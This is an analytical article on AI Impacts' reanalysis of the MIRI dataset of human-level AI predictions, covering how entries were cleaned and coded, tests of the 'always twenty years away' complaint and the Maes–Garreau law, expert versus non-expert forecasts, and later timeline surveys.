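# AI Impacts' reanalysis of the MIRI predictions dataset and its test of the Maes–Garreau law

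## What data did AI Impacts reanalyse, and how did it clean and code them?

The MIRI AI predictions dataset is a collection of public statements about when human-level AI will arrive. The statements date back to the 1950s and come from books, articles and interviews. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the collection while still called the Singularity Institute. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of MIRI published an analysis of it in 2012. In 2015 AI Impacts, a small research project founded by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano in 2014, published an edited version of the dataset and a new analysis.

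People collect such predictions partly to use them. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, drew on the edited data to help the funder Open Philanthropy think about the risks of advanced AI. But a common complaint about such forecasts is that they always put human-level AI about twenty years away, no matter who makes them or when. Another, known as the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict the technology will arrive around the end of their own lives. We can check whether these complaints are fair with a large enough collection of dated statements, provided that the entries are what they appear to be.

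### The original dataset

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and assembled 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, also counted scenarios, plans and outright claims of impossibility as predictions, such as an argument that computers cannot think because they lack bodies. Only the 95 predictions that could be read as giving a date for human-level AI are relevant here.

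Armstrong explained in an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, that hardly any predictors had attached a 50% chance to a particular year. Some gave ranges. Some entries were surveys of several experts, and others concerned child-like or superintelligent machines. Sotala sorted the entries into categories, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

Five days later Armstrong put the spreadsheet online. *AI timeline prediction data* describes two versions, one with his own estimates and one without. He encouraged readers to take the second, set their criteria in advance and publish whatever years they arrived at. He also noted that the data included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

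Grace and Christiano changed both the list of predictions and the estimates. They describe the work in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a web page published on 20 May 2015 and last updated in December 2020.

### What came out and what went in

The cleaned dataset has 65 predictions "at last count", but AI Impacts kept correcting the spreadsheet as it found errors and gaps, and warned that the file might not exactly match its description. The dataset shrank by thirty predictions overall, but AI Impacts deleted more than that, since it also added some it knew of that the original search had missed. The deleted entries are in the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most with a reason, so anyone who disagrees with a deletion can reverse it. Muehlhauser's review lists archived copies of both data files.

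Under one rule, AI Impacts removed summary results from large surveys, because it thought that a survey median and one person's public statement were different enough to consider separately. The clearest example is the survey that Donald Michie reported in 1973, which the original dataset included as a single prediction and which Grace and Christiano removed. Its 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to figures reproduced in Muehlhauser's *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), 27% of them expected adult human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Recording the survey as a single date hides that spread and gives 67 people the same weight as one journalist. The original dataset has few predictions from the period, so including or removing this one entry can noticeably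 change a comparison between old forecasts and new ones.

AI Impacts also removed entries that appeared to be the same data from different sources, and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, names five people who appear at least twice in the original dataset: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician I. J. Good. Their repeated entries made up a little over a tenth of the data.

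AI Impacts does not explain the ten-year limit, but presumably it wanted to avoid counting a few prolific forecasters several times, while still allowing that a person may reconsider after a decade. The limit can also remove evidence of how individuals revise their forecasts. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved his date by sixteen years, but because the two forecasts are only eight years apart, just one could stay under the rule.

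AI Impacts also removed data whose collection seemed biased if it saw no way to correct the bias. In some of these cases, it was concerned that the sampling method would have captured only early predictions. It also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI. The remaining changes were small typographic corrections and, according to AI Impacts, possibly some further deletions "for other similar reasons". This last category is vague, and readers can check it only by looking at the sheet of deleted entries.

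These edits had a fairly small effect on the results. Under Armstrong's own coding, the median date stayed at 2030 and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

### What cleaning could not fix

Deleting bad rows does not correct for missing forecasts or for statements attributed to people who never made them. Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the original collection, later went back to many of the sources and found several qualifying forecasts missing from the data. He also noted that much of the dataset had been compiled without access to primary sources, and that primary and secondary sources on this subject often disagree.

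Secondary sources can badly misreport predictions, as a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach shows. Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Darrach's name is in the original dataset. Some of the best-known evidence of early over-optimism may therefore reflect inaccurate reporting.

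Muehlhauser was also concerned about who the 65 predictors were. About 70% of the forecasts come from three groups. Five are from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a fairly close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the Kruel interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI. Contractors working with MIRI would have found these statements easily. Muehlhauser suggested that searchers with other social networks, for instance in machine learning, might have produced a rather different list.

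The interviews are also hard to reconcile with the rule against surveys. Kruel asked everyone more or less the same questions within a short period, much as a survey does. AI Impacts acknowledges this and sometimes treats the interviews as a survey, but it counts them as individual statements among the 65. If it excluded them, the cleaned dataset would shrink by more than a third.

### Turning sentences into years

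To compare predictions one needs them in a common form, and here the two teams took different routes.

Armstrong wanted one year for each prediction. If the predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down. If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year, and for a collection of expert opinions he took the median expert's. Some predictors spoke only of a partial AI or only of a superintelligent one. He used their dates unadjusted, reasoning that the list had roughly as many subhuman machines as superhuman ones and not many of either. Phrases like "during this century" can mean a range or an end-date, so he read extracts from the sources to decide which was meant. He always chose either a date in the prediction or the midpoint of a range. The result is called the Armstrong–Sotala median, which is a loose use of "median" because few of the predictors had mentioned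 probabilities.

AI Impacts recorded up to two numbers for each statement. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that it is less likely than not to exist. Both numbers reflect only what the statement implies and leave out any further beliefs the speaker may hold.

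Four sample statements show how the schemes differ. Suppose that someone made each of them in 2010.

| Statement | Armstrong–Sotala median | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | No clear rule; 2080 is the only date available | None | 2080 |
| "AI will come within about 100 years" | 2060 as a range, 2110 as an end-date | 2110 | None |
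| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 2505 as a range, 3000 as an end-date | 3000 | None |

The first statement is easy to code. AI Impacts takes 2045 as the year when AI becomes more likely than not, so it records 2045 for both of its measures, which matches Armstrong's date.

The second statement is hard to record as a single number. It rules out AI before 2080 but doesn't say what happens after that, so entering 2080 as the expected date would misrepresent a sceptic as expecting AI that year. Armstrong might well have left such a statement out of the 95 because it gives no arrival date. AI Impacts can keep it by entering 2080 as the maxIY and leaving the minPY blank.

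The third statement was AI Impacts' main example against the Armstrong–Sotala median. Under that measure, a prediction that AI will come "in about 100 years" is coded as 2110, but the same prediction with "within" instead of "in" is treated as a range and coded as its midpoint, 2060. Few speakers can have meant the two phrases to differ by fifty years. AI Impacts gives both a minPY of 2110, which seems closer to ordinary usage, although someone who says "within" may have an earlier date in mind.

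AI Impacts' own scheme handles the fourth case badly. Somebody who is certain of AI before the year 3000 probably expects it long before then, but the spreadsheet will show a minPY of 3000, and a reader who sees only that number may think the speaker is an extreme pessimist. Armstrong's midpoint of 2505 is hardly better. The real data do include distant dates, such as a prediction of 3012 made in 2012.

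The same weakness affects more ordinary entries, because the recorded date often depends on the question asked. AI Impacts imagines a person who thinks AI more likely than not by 2020. If someone asks whether there will be AI in 2060 and the person says yes, the coders enter a minPY of 2060. A minPY is therefore an upper bound on the year by which the speaker would give AI a 50% chance. Similarly, a maxIY is a lower bound, since a person who doubts that AI will exist in 2050 may also doubt it for 2065. Using both measures reflects how little some statements commit the speaker to more accurately than a single figure would, but the results are harder to summarise because the two columns do not contain the same set of people.

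The caption to a chart in AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* swaps the meanings of maxIY and minPY. It defines maxIY as the date after which AI is more likely than not, and minPY as the date before which it is less likely than not. Muehlhauser's 2015 review reproduces the caption.

AI Impacts agreed with Armstrong that independent readings of the same statements are useful. It kept his figures in the spreadsheet and did not present its own measures as a correction of them. It also added its own labels, splitting the predictions at the year 2000 and sorting the predictors, "as best we could", into researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It chose the 2000 cutoff without conscious attention to the data, beyond knowing that plenty of predictions had come later.

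Neither scheme specifies which event each date refers to. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, observed that some people mean a near-perfect replica of a human, while others mean software that can undercut a human worker without resembling one. Some require consciousness, and some care whether the machine is as cheap as a person. So two entries of 2040 may refer to events that one would reasonably expect to happen decades apart.

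AI Impacts did not rerun the 2012 findings on the cleaned data, partly because those findings were mostly qualitative. Armstrong and Sotala had reported no "visible difference" between experts and non-experts, for example (a comparison that Grace later traced to a misread spreadsheet column). If AI Impacts had seen a difference in the new graph, it could not have told whether the data had changed the answer or whether it was judging the graph differently. That is a fair point about judgements by eye, but Armstrong and Sotala also gave counts, such as the share of predictions that fell 16 to 25 years ahead, which could have been redone on the cleaned data. AI Impacts did take up some of the same questions by other methods, including a correlation between age and predicted time to AI as a test of the Maes–Garreau law.

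### The 65 statements among 1,300 predictions

AI Impacts removed surveys from the dataset and collected them separately. In June 2015 it combined the two collections and counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, which it described as having "varying levels of quality". Of these, 65 (about 5%) were individual statements, and the rest came from ten surveys.

The total is less impressive than it sounds because 888 of the predictions come from one informal online poll. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes how the futurist Bruce Klein asked "friends" of an unspecified nature in 2007 when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, which is a higher bar than matching it. The remaining predictions are individual statements and some 350 responses from nine other surveys, most of them small. AI Impacts lists 21 participants for a survey at the AGI-09 conference and 26 for one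 by William Bainbridge in 2005.

Adding the surveys raises the total from 65 predictions to 1,300, but the added predictions are of a different kind. Survey respondents answer someone else's question with some anonymity, whereas most of the 65 predictions came from people who chose to speak publicly about AI. The main exceptions came from people Kruel approached for interviews.

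## When did the predictors expect human-level AI?

Half of the minPYs in the cleaned dataset fall in 2037 or earlier. The median maxIY is 2033, and Armstrong's coding gives a median of 2030. AI Impacts published these medians alongside the means:

| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong–Sotala median, original dataset | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong–Sotala median, cleaned dataset | 2030 | 2046 |
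| maxIY, cleaned dataset | 2033 | 2067 |
| minPY, cleaned dataset | 2037 | 2067 |

The means are nearly useless because a few people gave very distant dates. A single date of 3012 in a column of about sixty entries raises the mean by some sixteen years but hardly affects the median. One or two such entries could explain the six-year rise in Armstrong's mean after cleaning, so the rise is not worth interpreting.

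The four years between the median maxIY and the median minPY are not a margin of error, because a prediction of "about 2045" is recorded as 2045 in both columns, and the more such predictions there are, the closer the two medians will be. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, the predicted dates differ by a century or so, so many must be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives.

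AI Impacts also plotted the share of minPYs that fall on or before each year. Each minPY is an upper bound, so the true curve lies somewhere to the left of the plotted one. But this holds only for people who have a minPY. The curve leaves out sceptics who gave only a maxIY, and adding them would probably push the median later.

The curve also mixes predictions made at very different times. The median minPY is 2024 for early predictions and 2042 for late ones. By December 2026, the dates given by about half of the early predictions had passed. Whether those predictions failed depends partly on what each person meant by human-level AI.

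### Early and late predictions

Time to AI allows a fairer comparison than predicted dates, since people writing in 1970 and 2010 could both say "25 years" and mean dates forty years apart. For minPY predictions, AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of the prediction and the time to AI. This is very weak, since the year of the prediction accounts for less than 2% of the variation (0.13² ≈ 0.017). If AI Impacts included the 2012 forecast of AI in 3012, that single outlier could explain much of the slight upward trend.

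AI Impacts then compared the share of early and late predictors who expected AI within any given number of years. The largest gap was about 15 percentage points, which it judged fairly likely to occur by chance. Its group counts total only 18 early and 41 late predictors, so the gap would have to be nearly 40 points to be significant at the 5% level on the usual (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) test. The data are consistent with no change in outlook, but the test could also have missed a fairly large one. Most of the predictions also come from the same decade or two, so the correlation is weak evidence about long-run trends, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

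The six predictions from before 1980 look different from the rest. All six gave a time to AI below the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

AI Impacts appears to have singled out these six after seeing that they were unusual, which makes the 1.6% figure less impressive. Other groups, such as the predictions from before 1970 or those from the 1980s, might have stood out instead, so the chance of finding some odd-looking group is well above 1.6%. The calculation also treats the six as independent, although early AI was a small field whose members probably influenced one another.

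Michie's 1972 survey is some evidence that early optimism about AI was not general. Its median answer was 50 years, the third longest among the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. The questionnaire apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 30 years may have had to choose 50. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected AI to take more than 20 years. AI Impacts considered this substantial evidence because Michie had about ten times as many respondents as there are early statements. The simplest explanation is that the people who made bold public forecasts were more optimistic than their colleagues.

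### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the original 95 predictions (36%) clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong's use of midpoints may have enlarged this cluster by turning "within 40 years" into a wait of 20. Under AI Impacts' coding, the median wait is 30 years, so at least half of the minPYs fall beyond that range. AI Impacts found weak evidence that people tend to predict AI around 20 years out, and little evidence that any bias was responsible.

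The data better fit the second part of the complaint, that the predicted date keeps receding. Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, while staying 10 to 50 years away. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may default to this range. Anything under 10 years seems too soon when nobody can see a clear path, and anything over 50 seems overconfident unless one has specific obstacles in mind.

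A receding date is some evidence, but not proof, that forecasters are not learning from events. AI Impacts pointed out that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed. Suppose a person gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived already. The median wait is then about 23 years, and if AI has still not arrived a decade later, the median wait is still about 23 years. This person would seem to keep making the same mistake, but their beliefs would be consistent throughout. Whether their forecasts were reasonable depends on whether 3% was a sensible estimate and whether anything in that decade should have changed it.

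Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions old enough to have failed had much the same distribution as the full set, and inferred that recent predictions were likely to be wrong in similar ways. AI Impacts objected that this comparison has a selection bias, because predictions with short timelines fail first.

Suppose, in an example adapted from AI Impacts, that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all three of the 10-year groups have been proved wrong, but only two of the 20-year groups and one of the 30-year groups. Half of the failed predictions are 10-year ones, compared with a third of all predictions. So if forecasting habits never change, the failed predictions should tend to be shorter than the full set. If the failed predictions and the full set look the same, later forecasters must have made fewer long predictions.

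The bias would be small if the predictions were made much further apart in time than the predicted waits for human-level AI, but in this dataset both are around twenty years. Comparing early and late predictions directly gives better evidence, and it suggests that prediction habits changed little, although 18 early predictions are too few to be sure.

### Statements and surveys

AI Impacts matched seven survey results with late statements from similar kinds of people, to see how far volunteered forecasts differ from survey answers. The survey years and most other survey details come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015).

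| Survey | Participants | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein, 2007 | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
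| AI@50 conference, 2006 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Others, mostly in technology | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts reported that the surveys gave dates for human-level AI up to two decades later than the statements did, and about one decade later overall. It presented this as a rough estimate, and the individual rows support it rather weakly.

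The Bainbridge row has the largest difference, but it depends on a number that conflicts with AI Impacts' own results. The table uses 2062 as the median for "other" predictors, while AI Impacts' table of medians by group gives 2101. AI Impacts does not explain the discrepancy. It may come from later edits to the data, since the category had only six late predictors and adding, removing or re-coding one of them could move the median by decades. If 2101 is correct, the Bainbridge survey's date is 16 years *earlier* than the median of the statements. The surveys in the three rows that use 2062 as the end of a range would still fall within the range, but the ranges would be so wide that almost any survey would fit.

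The Kruel rows have a different problem. Many of the 29 late AI and AGI researchers in the dataset are people Kruel interviewed, so these rows largely compare his interviews with themselves. AGI-09 avoids both problems, but it was a small survey, and its question was when a machine would pass the Turing test, which some people think requires only holding a normal conversation.

Some of the survey medians are also imprecise. Klein's median answer was the range 2030–2050, and the table uses 2050. The median answer at AI@50 was "more than 50 years", so 2056 is a minimum.

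The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because many of the surveys asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of existing, whereas a minPY can be later than the speaker's own 50% date. Correcting for this would move the statements earlier. But Grace noted that the median of all predictions since 2000 was 2042, in line with recent surveys, which mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050. Pooling all the predictors therefore leaves little or no gap.

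A gap like this would suggest publication bias. Someone who expects AI in 15 years is probably more likely to write about it, and to be quoted by journalists, than someone who expects it in 150 years, because the claim is more exciting. Whether a prediction is interesting matters much less once someone is filling in a survey. AI Impacts concluded that this bias makes the median prediction in public statements less than a decade too early.

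AI Impacts also worried about a bias that surveys don't remove, which is that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. It thought this could shift median predictions by around two decades in groups selected for optimism. A more recent case is a group of forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, but Epoch AI characterised them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

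### Forecasts since the reanalysis

Later surveys have been much larger and more careful about definitions. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey the year before, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

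The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though the two events seem almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. People who chose a year for each probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while people who chose a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The ten-year gap between the dataset's 2037 and the survey's 2047 is smaller than either of these differences.

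The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts a panel made in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen by 2100 would move the experts' 50% date to the late 2050s, by rough interpolation.

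The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate by the AI evaluator METR, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

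| Forecast | Date made | Event | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' cleaned dataset | 1950s to 2010s | Human-level AI, variously defined | 2037 (median minPY) |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists, for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
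| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dataset's medians fall between the AI Futures Project's dates and those of the broad surveys. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is a higher bar than matching an ordinary person, yet it has the earlier date, so definitions don't explain the difference. Timing may partly explain it, because neither survey's respondents could consider the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast in November.

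Some forecasts still follow the "twenty years away" pattern. The 2023 survey's date for all tasks and the 2026 panel's date for AGI were both 24 years ahead. Public statements now often give much shorter timelines. The LessWrong writer jessicata collected predictions made in 2025 and found that a significant cluster of the predictors expected very large effects by 2030. Like the MIRI collection, this is a convenience sample, and jessicata warned that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

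Individual forecasters have also changed their predictions substantially. In 2025, when Lifland ran his group's model with his median parameters, it gave March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher, about five years later than his forecast of November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

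## Did experts and non-experts predict different dates?

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts had predicted about the same dates for human-level AI. In May 2016 Grace showed that the two had apparently misread a column of their own spreadsheet. AI Impacts had meanwhile sorted the predictors into its own groups. The dates predicted by these groups do seem to differ, although all the groups are small.

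### The 2012 finding

Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 of the 95 predictions as made by people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, and the other 33 as made by non-experts (journalists, writers and amateurs). They expected the experts to do better, but the two groups' graphs of time to AI looked almost identical. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. They thought both groups might be reasoning in the same way, "thus negating the point of expertise".

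Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to doubt the experts. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI gets no such feedback. Of the ten features Armstrong and Sotala listed that affect expert performance on a task, the only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that experts still have no track record on AGI.

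Matching dates are weak evidence that expertise is useless. A journalist who repeats a researcher's forecast gives the same date, however much the researcher knows. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the experts might still be more accurate.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet has no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight of its columns record how each predictor arrived at a date, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered experts who gave their intuition without further justification and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. The category would therefore include a journalist who cited an AI researcher but not an AI researcher who argued from trends in computer hardware.

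The numbers match the 2012 paper exactly, with 62 predictions labeled "expert authority" and 33 not. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Sotala explained on his blog that he had coded the data, and that a misunderstanding of his codes had led to the wrong conclusion. He added that Grace could spot the mistake because the data were public.

Kurzweil, Good and the three other people with repeated entries were each classified at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Grace also noticed people who seemed to be in the wrong group. For example, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky said was made up.

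Grace did not check every entry, but counted about ten obviously doubtful classifications. Ten errors would make a difference between the groups harder to see, but probably not hide a large one. For example, if five of the 33 "non-experts" were really experts and five of the 62 "experts" were not, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 15.

The 2012 comparison shows only that predictions based on expert authority resembled those based on models and other arguments. Grace did not find this surprising, because whether people give their reasons on a particular occasion is probably fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

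Sotala argued that the paper's broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines, did not depend on the mistaken comparison, because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research gave reasons to expect poor performance. These are good reasons to doubt the experts, but none of them shows that experts do no better than non-experts, who might do even worse.

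### AI Impacts' four groups

AI Impacts had published its own comparison in 2015, using the cleaned dataset:

| Group | Late predictors | Late median minPY | Early predictors | Early median minPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 0 | None |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 7 | 1988 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 8 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 3 | 2036 |

*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) describes the sorting as quick and imprecise. It relied mostly on Christiano's knowledge of the fields and the people, plus some Googling. Christiano did not think he had looked at the predicted dates before sorting, but he probably knew some of them already. The imprecision matters most for the futurists and the others, who number only 12 between them. Grace suspected that Christiano might have recognised futurists partly by their confidence about futuristic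 technology. If so, the sorting produced some of the 71-year gap between the two medians.

The early figures are of little use for comparing experts with non-experts. Early AI researchers seem far more optimistic than early futurists, with a median predicted date of 1988 compared with 2031, but they mostly made their predictions much earlier. People in every period tended to predict similar waits, so those who made predictions earlier tended to give earlier dates.

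After Grace found the error, Armstrong used AI Impacts' groups to produce a replacement for the 2012 graphs. He calculated how many people in each group had a minPY 10 to 25 years away, and how many had one more than 75 years away:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
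| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but still saw some patterns: AGI researchers were optimistic and fairly similar to futurists, the others were pessimistic, and every group except the others tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years.

His percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the 2012 comparison can be repeated with better labels. If AGI and AI researchers count as experts, 13 of 35 experts (37%) predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, as did 8 of 23 futurists and others (35%). Experts and non-experts may therefore have clustered in much the same way, as Armstrong and Sotala thought, but this is because each category combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one, and the differences cancel out. For dates more than 75 years away, the shares are 17% of experts and 30% of non-experts, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this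 small.

### Why did AGI researchers expect AI sooner?

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the most interesting difference, partly because these are the two largest late groups. About 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of 13) gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups had the same outlook, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur roughly 3 to 6% of the time, so the evidence that their outlooks differ is suggestive but not conclusive.

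AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers predicted earlier dates only because they made their predictions earlier. In Kruel's interviews, everyone answered at about the same time, and the AGI researchers' median date was still 31 years earlier than that of the other AI researchers.

Grace considered three explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may know more, and if human-level AI is coming soon, they might see this first because they work on it directly. They may instead underestimate how long their own work will take, as people often do. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, since a researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has less reason to work on it. We should give AGI researchers' forecasts extra weight if they know more, but discount them if the gap comes from either of the other two causes.

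Grace hoped that the shapes of the two groups' curves might help to decide. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic. Unfortunately, all three explanations can produce a gap that widens like this. Suppose that five ordinary AI researchers expect to wait 10, 20, 40, 80 and 120 years, with a median of 40:

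| Why AGI researchers differ | Their expected waits | Median |
|---|---|---|
| They know that AI is about 20 years away | 15, 20, 25 | 20 |
| Overoptimism halves every wait | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 | 20 |
| Only the three most optimistic enter the field | 10, 20, 40 | 20 |

In each case the median is 20 and the gap is widest among the latest predictions. The cases differ mainly at the extremes, and with 13 AGI researchers there are very few extreme predictions. Grace concluded that the curves roughly fit all three explanations.

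She did find it hard to imagine that selection played no part. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people's views on AI timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as how optimistic they are in general. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to go into AGI, AGI researchers will give the earliest dates even if everyone is reasonable and equally well informed.

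This bias affects the overall medians because AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 late predictions, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. AI Impacts thought the bias was probably no larger than the gaps between the groups: about two decades between AGI and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It attributed most of the bias to the smaller, selected groups, because the average view in a large field hardly changes when a few optimists leave it for a small one.

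The upper limit may be too low, because it assumes that no other factor offsets selection. AGI researchers might know of obstacles that make them expect later dates, and selection would then have to be stronger than the 18-year gap suggests.

Forecasts from the same people before and after they entered the field would be more informative. If optimists choose AGI research, they should have given early dates before they joined. If people become overoptimistic about their own projects, their dates should move earlier after they join.

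### Do the groups still differ?

The closest modern equivalent of the AGI researchers may be the staff of companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would automate AI research. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

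The interviewees' explanations were much like Grace's. One former company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, and sceptics pointed out that the labs have investors to impress. But some also described an academic culture that rewards criticism, and one said that bringing up an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Part of the gap may therefore come from academics being too cautious in their views, or at least in what they are willing to say. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews were mainly about the path to automation and its risks, so they don't provide new dates to compare with the 2033 and 2051 medians.

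A much larger study found almost no differences between types of expert. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Industry staff were not noticeably more optimistic than the other groups.

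This does not rule out the difference that Field and colleagues described. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the views of the other 56 could have hidden a difference specific to those companies. Those companies' leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, earlier than most of the panel expected it.

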